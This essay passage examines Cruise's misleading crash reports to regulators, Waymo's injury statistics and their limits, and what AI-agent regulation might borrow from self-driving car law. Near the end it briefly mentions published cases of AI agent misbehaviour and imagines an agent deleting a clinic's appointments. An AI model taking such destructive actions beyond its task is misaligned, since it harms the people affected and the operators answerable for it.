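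Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise's employees summarised the crash on a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but that part failed to play. The written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. Cruise gave the agency the full video the same day but did not correct the written account, even in a second report ten days after the crash.

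California's regulators had similar trouble. The DMV said Cruise did not disclose the second movement when they met on 3 October, but Cruise disputed this. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, asked for information on 5 October and received the video on 19 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled its cars to change the software.

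A law firm hired by Cruise attributed the omissions to poor leadership and bad judgement, and did not find that the company had set out to deceive regulators. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that the firm was still reviewing documents when it reported and had not been able to interview some employees.

| Consequence for Cruise | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the injured woman | $8 million |
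| Federal safety agency's penalty | $1.5 million |
| Federal criminal fine, with prosecution deferred | $500,000 |
| State utilities commission's fine | $112,500 |

The smallest of these was the maximum the commission could impose, $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). It was about 1.4% of the settlement. Fines of that size would do little to persuade a company to volunteer damaging facts. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more, because it could not run driverless taxis in its home city without them. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

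The injured woman did better than most victims of hit-and-run drivers because she had a solvent company to claim from and the car had recorded the incident. Like a fleeing driver, Cruise had a motive to hide what happened, but it could not hide the car or the woman. Within weeks, regulators had compared its account with the video.

### Are people outside the cars safer?

Waymo publishes the most detailed figures. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares the injury crashes it has reported to NHTSA with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. It bases the estimate on police reports and traffic counts from the counties where its cars drive, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where they drive most.

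Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises its figure for human drivers to account for them. The last column of the table removes that correction.

| Injury crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, Waymo's estimate | Human drivers, police reports only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | about 63 |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | about 44 |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | about 29 |

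Waymo's estimate implies 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, or about 89% fewer without the correction. Only a very large error in the human figure could explain the whole gap.

The best independent check is the study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. They read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. But the study covered only 50 million miles, in which Waymo had one such crash with a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about four. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be from 3% to 169% of the human rate. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had between two and three. The study therefore supports the general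 finding, but the evidence on people outside the cars comes mainly from Waymo.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. The reinsurer Swiss Re made the comparison in collaboration with Waymo.

About half of the driverless Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026) estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes involving driverless and human-driven cars cause injury. The empty seats don't explain the pedestrian figures, since an empty car can injure a pedestrian as badly as a full one.

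A more serious limit is that the companies write the crash reports. Jang used a language model to classify the reports and checked the results against separate data on which part of the car was hit. Of 26 crashes where that data showed the self-driving car striking the other party, the model identified only seven from the reports. Some of the misses were the model's error, but Jang found that its classifications drifted towards the operator's framing of events. George Graham's accident news service had the same weakness in the 1920s.

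Waymo's results also don't show how safe other companies' cars are, because no other company publishes enough mileage for a comparison. They show little about deaths so far, because American drivers kill a pedestrian only about once every 450 million miles, which is more than Waymo has driven. The rates are per mile, so if cheap robotaxis greatly increased traffic, pedestrians would lose some of the benefit. At Waymo's current rate, though, the miles would have to rise about thirteenfold to cancel all of it.

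### What legislators could build on

Motoring law could be adapted to self-driving cars largely because so much of it could stay the same. The car is still a physical object, so a Californian officer can stop it and leave a notice inside. The company knows where each of its cars is, so emergency officials can order it to clear them from an area within two minutes, and a company that ignores the order can lose its permit. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is robots.txt, which has no such penalty.

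Each fleet also had a known company behind it. Waymo develops the software, runs the cars and holds the permits, so California did not have to decide which business should receive a notice. A travel agency's booking agent is developed by one business and operated by another, so a legislature would need something like Britain's authorised entity to establish who is responsible for it. An agent built on an open-weight model and run from someone's home may have nobody who could fill that role.

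Britain could require insurers to pay first because almost every car already had a policy. Many operators of AI agents have no policy that clearly covers harm to strangers, so the same rule might not help a clinic whose appointments an agent deleted.

Crash reporting may be the most useful part to copy. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Researchers got the number of crashes from these reports and the miles driven from Waymo. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require mileage reports too, because it is hard to judge risk from a crash count without the distance driven. California's new rules require mileage reports.

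For AI agents, there is no public rate of harm and no human rate to compare it with. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October 2026, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that is 19 in a million tasks or 19 in a billion. To set a rate, regulators would first have to choose a unit, such as hours of operation or actions taken on other people's systems. They would also need a human baseline, but while police have recorded road crashes for a century, nobody keeps a comparable record of how often office workers damage strangers' computers.
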